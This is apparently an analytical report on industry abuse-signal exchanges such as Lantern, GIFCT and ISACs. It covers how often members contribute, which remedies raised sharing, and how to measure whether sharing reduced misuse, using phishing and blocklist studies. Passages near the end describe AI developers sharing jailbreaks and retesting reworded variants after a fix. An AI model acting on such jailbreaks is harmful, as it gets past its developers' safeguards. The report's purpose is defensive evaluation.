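RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality centre, recorded nearly 20,000 shares in 2025. If the 59% of members that shared refers to core members, about 196 companies shared an average of 100 items each, or two a week. That rate looks better than Lantern's, but RH-ISAC doesn't define a share, which could be anything from a detailed analysis to a short message. RH-ISAC also deals mostly with information about machines, which is less risky to share.

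GIFCT doesn't say how many members add hashes. It names 23 companies and services that have connected to its database or are doing so. That number equals 59% of its membership, down from 73% in 2024, when GIFCT named 24 and had 33 members. GIFCT is therefore gaining members faster than it is connecting them. Members rarely even comment on each other's hashes, though this takes little effort, and GIFCT has been trying to find out why.

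The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing has had similar trouble. The inspector general's office that reviews it recommended getting participants to share more (DHS OIG, 2020), and many later left. The Frontier Model Forum says only that its member firms have shared information. With six members, it might be reluctant to publish how many have contributed because outsiders could guess who had contributed nothing.

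### Members that only receive

A company that contributes nothing can still use shared signals to protect its users, and this takes nothing away from other members because any number of companies can use the same signal. Western Union cannot upload to Lantern, but it says the programme's leads helped it identify suspicious activity possibly linked to child exploitation or sextortion. It receives very few leads on sextortion from the police. Excluding it for not contributing would have deprived it of Lantern's leads without benefiting other members.

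The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) shows that an exchange can work well even if most users only receive information. According to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*, its Image Intercept tool had checked more than 12.5 million files from platforms by the end of 2025 and found over 16,000 matches, about one in 780. The platforms don't need to find new images because the charity's own staff build most of the list that files are checked against.

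Lantern can't rely on receivers in the same way. Only Discord can see what happens in a private Discord chat, so if Discord doesn't report an offender there, no outside analyst can do it instead. Receiving members can at least report whether a signal was useful. This takes less effort than finding a new offender, and it helps senders learn which work to repeat. Extra receivers do little harm unless the information is dangerous or personal.

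### Which remedies have worked

Lantern expects members, at a minimum, to regularly upload signals, comment on other companies' signals or report outcomes. The number of members meeting this standard rose from 12 in 2024 to 23 in 2025, the clearest improvement at any of these bodies. Fear of expulsion probably doesn't explain the rise, because the contribution guidelines were voluntary and the company that had to leave in 2024 had failed the compliance requirements. New working groups, in which investigators discuss particular kinds of abuse, may have helped more. The Tech Coalition published the names of the eight inactive companies only after the year had ended, so any effect of doing so would appear in the 2026 figures.

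Tiered access has not had a real test as a reward for contributing. Lantern has tiers, but they depend on the type of company. Some financial institutions are exploring ways to contribute signals, according to Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*. The Initiative, an alliance concerned with free expression and privacy, warns that many industries outside technology lack established frameworks and human rights experience. Lantern's restriction by company type may therefore be sensible, but it keeps out signals that some members might be willing to send.

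A neutral team of analysts has the strongest record. The Internet Watch Foundation's staff keep adding to its list without waiting for companies to contribute. FS-ISAC's analysts add detail to what its members send, and GIFCT's staff can now create hashes themselves. Members pay for such a team through fees or donations, which are much easier to collect than good signals. The team can't search private accounts or payment records, so it works best for material that people post publicly or report.

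Anonymity makes it less embarrassing to contribute. GIFCT's hashes carry no link to the service where a member found the material, and ISACs can withhold a victim's name. Neither GIFCT nor the ISACs publish figures showing how much more members share as a result. Anonymity also makes free-riders harder to spot, which weakens the threat that keeps members cooperating over repeated dealings. FS-ISAC partly gets around this by giving public awards to people who share intelligence. In 2025 it honoured four people, from Citi, Fifth Third Bank, M&G and Banca Mifel.

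Helping small companies has brought in members, but there is less evidence that it has led to more shared signals. While working with GIFCT's advisers in 2025, three companies published their first transparency reports and six made public commitments to human rights. These are conditions of membership, and a company can meet them without adding a hash. Image Intercept gives a platform something it can use immediately, and its matches are easier to count.

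Laws can compel companies that would never volunteer. US law requires companies to report abuse material to NCMEC, and about four times as many do so as use its voluntary hash list. Some companies that don't use NCMEC's list use others, but the gap suggests that requiring companies to use a hash list, as Britain does, could protect many more people. A duty to contribute leads would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a company runs the matching software but can't easily tell whether its investigators noticed an offender and didn't share the lead.

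## Measuring whether sharing reduced misuse

Rules and rewards can get companies to share more signals, but more signals don't necessarily mean less misuse. A signal has to pass through several steps before it reduces misuse, and it can fail at any of them. The table shows these steps for a username that company A shares with company B.

| Step | What happens | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | A uploads the username | Lantern, GIFCT, NCMEC and the IWF publish totals |
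| Received | B's software or staff collect it | Usually only the number of companies with access |
| Matched | B finds an account under that name | The IWF, for its Image Intercept tool |
| Acted on | B confirms a breach and bans the user | Lantern |
| Harm prevented | The user would otherwise have gone on abusing people on B's service | Individual cases only |
| Total misuse reduced | The user doesn't carry on somewhere else | None |

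Most bodies' figures cover only the first step or the first two. Lantern's extend to the fourth, but they can't show how much abuse sharing prevented.

### Why a count of bans overstates the effect

The Tech Coalition describes Lantern's enforcement figures as "net new outcomes" because they exclude actions the sender had already taken. But the figures can include accounts that the recipient would soon have found by itself. To measure the effect of sharing, a company needs to know what would have happened without the signal, and its enforcement records can't show that.

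Double counting also inflates the totals. One person may have several accounts, so the 18 Cash App accounts that Block closed after a Lantern lead may have belonged to fewer than 18 people. Two programmes can also count the same result, for example when Meta reports a case to NCMEC and shares it through Lantern.

Some offenders also move elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. They may open a new account on the same service, as the resellers behind distillation campaigns do, or switch to a service outside the group. If they switch to an outside service, the group's members would see less abuse even if the total stayed the same. Displacement is probably rarely complete, because offenders lose time, contacts and followers when they move, but members can't measure it from their own records.

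### An invented example with 1,000 accounts

In this invented example, company A shares the usernames of 1,000 accounts it has banned. Company B checks them against its own service.

| Step | Number left | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| A shares usernames | 1,000 | |
| B checks them in time | 900 | 100 sit unread until they are out of date |
| B finds a matching account | 400 | 500 have no account at B |
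| The account is still active | 280 | B had already banned 120 |
| B confirms a breach and bans the account | 240 | 40 belong to someone else or broke no rule |
| Separate people behind those accounts | 200 | 40 are second accounts |
| B would not have caught the person within a month | 120 | B would have found 80 by itself |
| The person does not return to B | 70 | 50 come back under new names |
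| The person does not move to an outside service | 45 | 25 move |

B would report 240 banned accounts, but sharing stopped only 45 people. If B counted every match, including accounts it had already banned, it would report 400.

The benefit goes beyond the 45. B would have caught the 80 people anyway, but if sharing let it ban them an average of ten days earlier, that prevented 800 days of possible abuse. One of the 240 accounts might also lead B's investigators to a network that A had never seen. B can count the matches, earlier bans and new bans in its own records, but it can only estimate how many people it would have caught without help.

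### Phishing sites that one company knew about and another didn't

Few researchers have tried to measure whether sharing information reduces misuse. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, noted that little work had quantified the benefits of sharing, although many people considered it important.

An early attempt looked at phishing. Banks hire specialist companies to get fake banking websites taken down, and each company keeps its own list of sites. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, obtained six months of lists from several sources, including two takedown companies that did not share with each other. This let them identify fake sites that one company knew about but the company hired to remove them did not. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains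 how the bad guys take over personal computers*, more than a third of the pages impersonating banks were in this group.

Moore and Clayton found that phishing sites stayed online about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer on average if it learned of them late, according to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about their paper. Clayton's *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* (2008) gives separate figures for a single brand whose owner supplied data. On free web hosts, fake sites lasted 4.3 hours on average if the brand's owner knew about them and 114.7 hours if it didn't. The median for sites the owner didn't know about was 29 hours, so a minority of very long-lived sites accounts for much of the difference.

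Clayton's slides also estimate what sharing would have changed over six months.

| | Clients of company A | Clients of company B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that fake sites were online | 1,005,000 | 78,000 |
| Estimated hours with sharing | 418,000 | 61,000 |
| Reduction | 58% | 22% |

Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put $326 million a year at risk. They called their model "rough and ready", and the comparison of site lifetimes is much stronger evidence. Even that comparison has a weakness, because the sites a company misses may differ from those it finds. Some may be on hosts that respond slowly to everyone, so they would have stayed up longer even if the company had known about them.

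A phishing site that stays online for weeks may still do little harm if criminals have stopped sending people to it. *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (Moore, Clayton and Stern) compared phishing sites with records of spam. According to Threatpost, about 60% of the sites still online after a month continued to appear in new spam, so long lifetimes seem to expose more people to fraud. But the study didn't test whether criminals would respond to faster removal by setting up more sites.

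The estimate also assumes that companies would search just as hard if they had to share. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, disputed this in a comment on the blog post. He argued that the best companies would leave the business if they had to give their data to weaker competitors. Olson had a commercial interest in the question, but a study of existing lists can't rule out his prediction.

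### How much abuse six Google services had in common

*The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016) simulated an exchange between six Google services, including Gmail and YouTube. It used 45 million internet addresses that the services had linked to abuse over two weeks in April 2015. For each pair of services, it calculated how much of one service's abuse came from addresses that the other had flagged on the same day.

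An average service could have blocked 14% of its abusive traffic using the other services' reports. The best result was for fake accounts, 43% of which came from addresses that had also failed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to stop automated software. But people also fail CAPTCHAs, and counting only addresses that failed at least 90% of the time reduced the overlap to 10%.

Of the shared addresses, 62% also carried legitimate traffic, so blocking them all would have shut out many innocent people. The account sign-up service could have turned away up to 16% of legitimate new users, depending on whose list it used. Two-thirds of the addresses were used for abuse on only one day of the fortnight, so acting on old reports would have caused more mistakes.

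The 14% covers only abuse that the receiving service had already detected, sometimes after the damage was done, so it doesn't measure how much extra abuse sharing would catch. Sharing might have helped the service act earlier, but Thomas and colleagues had only the day of each attack, so it is unclear which service saw an address first. Sharing might also have exposed abuse that a service had missed, which the study couldn't count.

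The simulation also covered only Google's own services, so it left out legal review, contracts and competitors' reluctance to share. Rival companies would probably share less information, and share it more slowly.

### A volunteer blocklist during the pandemic

Volunteers set up the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition in March 2020 to collect and publish malicious domains that exploited the pandemic. It had more than 4,000 members. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed 46,832 domains on the coalition's public blocklist until July 2020 and checked whether existing defences had acted on each domain before the coalition listed it. These defences were domain registration companies, which can disable domains, and Google Safe Browsing, which supplies warnings to major web browsers.

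At least one of these defences had acted first on 58.4% of the domains, but on only 25.1% of those with names related to COVID-19. The coalition was therefore much more useful against the new threat it had set out to fight. However, COVID-19 domains made up just 2.6% of its list, a smaller share than domains containing the word "whatsapp".

The coalition's quality check caused much of this. The coalition generally accepted a domain automatically only if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security products, had already flagged it as malicious. This kept mistakes low but favoured domains that other defenders already knew about. Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through the coalition's main sharing group reached the blocklist. Commercial security firms supplied most of the other domains on it.

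Bouwman and colleagues probably overstate the benefit when they conclude that the list improved protection against the 41.6% of domains on which the other defences acted later or not at all. When they visited a sample of 250 domains within four hours of listing, 71% were unavailable. Some may have been hidden from researchers, but others were presumably offline, and blocking those would not have protected anyone.

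The best evidence that the list changed anything comes from Quad9, a service that blocks malicious domains for its users. Quad9 appeared to adopt the list in May 2020. At one point before then, it was blocking only 30% of the listed domains, and afterwards it blocked almost all of them. This shows that a recipient acted on the list, but not how many people then tried to visit the blocked sites.

All three studies concern spam, phishing and similar abuse, where researchers can observe websites and internet addresses from outside. The evidence is weaker for child abuse, terrorist material and AI misuse. The 2025 reports from Lantern, GIFCT, NCMEC and the IWF give counts and cases but don't estimate what would have happened without sharing, and the Frontier Model Forum has not published even the counts. The lapses of the 2015 cyber sharing law did not supply the missing evidence either, because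 debate about them was mainly about whether companies shared less, rather than whether attackers succeeded more often.

### Four ways to test an exchange

The easiest improvement, which Lantern planned for 2026, is to add a question to every outcome report asking whether the recipient had already acted on the account or file. In the invented example, this would separate the 120 earlier bans from the 240 new ones. The answer sets an upper limit on how many bans sharing could have caused, but it doesn't show what the recipient would have found on its own a week later.

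An exchange can measure what sharing adds by randomly delaying some leads. Suppose it releases 1,000 randomly chosen leads immediately and holds another 1,000 for a week. Recipients then check both groups and find they have banned accounts matching 24% of the released leads and 8% of the held ones. They found that 8% without help, so sharing added 16 percentage points, or 160 leads with a ban. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 13 to 19 points. With only 100 leads in each group, it would run from about 6 to 26, so small exchanges would need to combine several months of data.

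The exchange should randomize whole cases rather than individual signals. Otherwise, it might release an offender's email address while holding back the same person's username, and the recipient would find the account anyway.

Staggering admission lets the exchange compare companies instead of leads. If ten qualified companies apply and the exchange can train only five at a time, it can draw lots and compare those that join with those that wait. User reports, or regular checks of a random sample of accounts, would measure misuse better than the number of bans, since new members will ban more people simply by looking harder.

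Displacement can distort this comparison too. Suppose two services each have 100 offenders, and one joins. It loses 30, but 20 of those move to the service that is still waiting to join. The new member now has 70 offenders and the other has 120, a difference of 50, although the total has fallen by only 10. Researchers should therefore report the combined total for both groups as well as the difference between them.

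Researchers can plant test items to measure how quickly information travels. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors. Each program contacted a unique web address when someone ran it, so the researchers could follow it from one company to another. About two-thirds of the vendors analysed the program, usually within half an hour, but only 17% shared what they had extracted. Some DNS services, which look up web addresses for users, blocked the domains, often within a day. Takedowns took 8 to 11 days, and only two of the 30 vendors contributed to one.

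One vendor waited about two days before passing on its program, which delayed everything that followed. An exchange could find such bottlenecks with far fewer resources. GIFCT, for instance, could add the hash of a harmless picture to its database, post the picture from test accounts on members' services, and record when each member noticed it. Members should agree to the test in advance but not be told its date. The exchange should never use illegal material or a real person's details.

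Planted items measure the delay and reach of sharing but not its effect on misuse, because nobody is misusing them. Galloway and colleagues also sent only a few programs to each vendor, so their results may not be typical of how vendors handle real malware.

An AI developer that receives a jailbreak from another company could run it on its own model when it arrives and again a month later, along with reworded versions its engineers haven't seen. If the original fails but the reworded versions still work, the developer has blocked the original wording without fixing the weakness.

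### The objection to withholding signals

A randomised delay means someone knows about a possible offender and deliberately doesn't tell a company that could stop him. If he is in contact with a child, a week's delay could allow terrible harm, and better statistics can't justify that. The same applies to a live attack or a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon.

An exchange can exclude all urgent cases and test only signals where a short delay carries little risk, such as old web addresses or signs of distillation. The results may not apply to urgent cases, but that limitation is acceptable.

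A company can also use delays that already exist. If it checks Lantern's signals by hand, it can't review them all on the day they arrive, so it can handle urgent leads first and review the rest in random order. The random order doesn't change the average wait, and it lets the company compare leads reviewed early with those reviewed late without deliberately holding any back.

Another option is to send every signal immediately and randomise only which cases get extra help. The two companies' investigators don't have time for a call about every case, so they might hold calls for a randomly chosen half. This would show whether the calls are worth the effort, but not whether sharing the signals is.

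Never testing also has ethical drawbacks. Investigators who spend their days on useless leads have less time for those that could protect someone, and innocent people can lose their accounts because of wrong leads. An outside ethics board should approve any trial that delays signals and be able to stop it early.

### The smallest useful set of figures

An exchange doesn't need to run a trial every year, but it should publish these five figures for each type of signal:

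- the number of separate cases shared, and how many companies received them
- the median delay between the sender's detection and the recipient's first check, and the delay for the slowest tenth
- the number of matches, divided into those the recipient had already acted on and those that were new to it
- the number of new matches that led to action, and how many of those actions the company later reversed
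- the number of offenders who were back on the same service within 30 days, as far as the company could tell

For jailbreaks, a match would mean that the prompt worked on the recipient's model, and a return would mean that a reworded version worked after the fix.

Each figure should come with the number of companies that supplied it, since a change in the total could reflect which companies answered. The exchange should keep its definitions the same from year to year, or publish both versions when it changes one.
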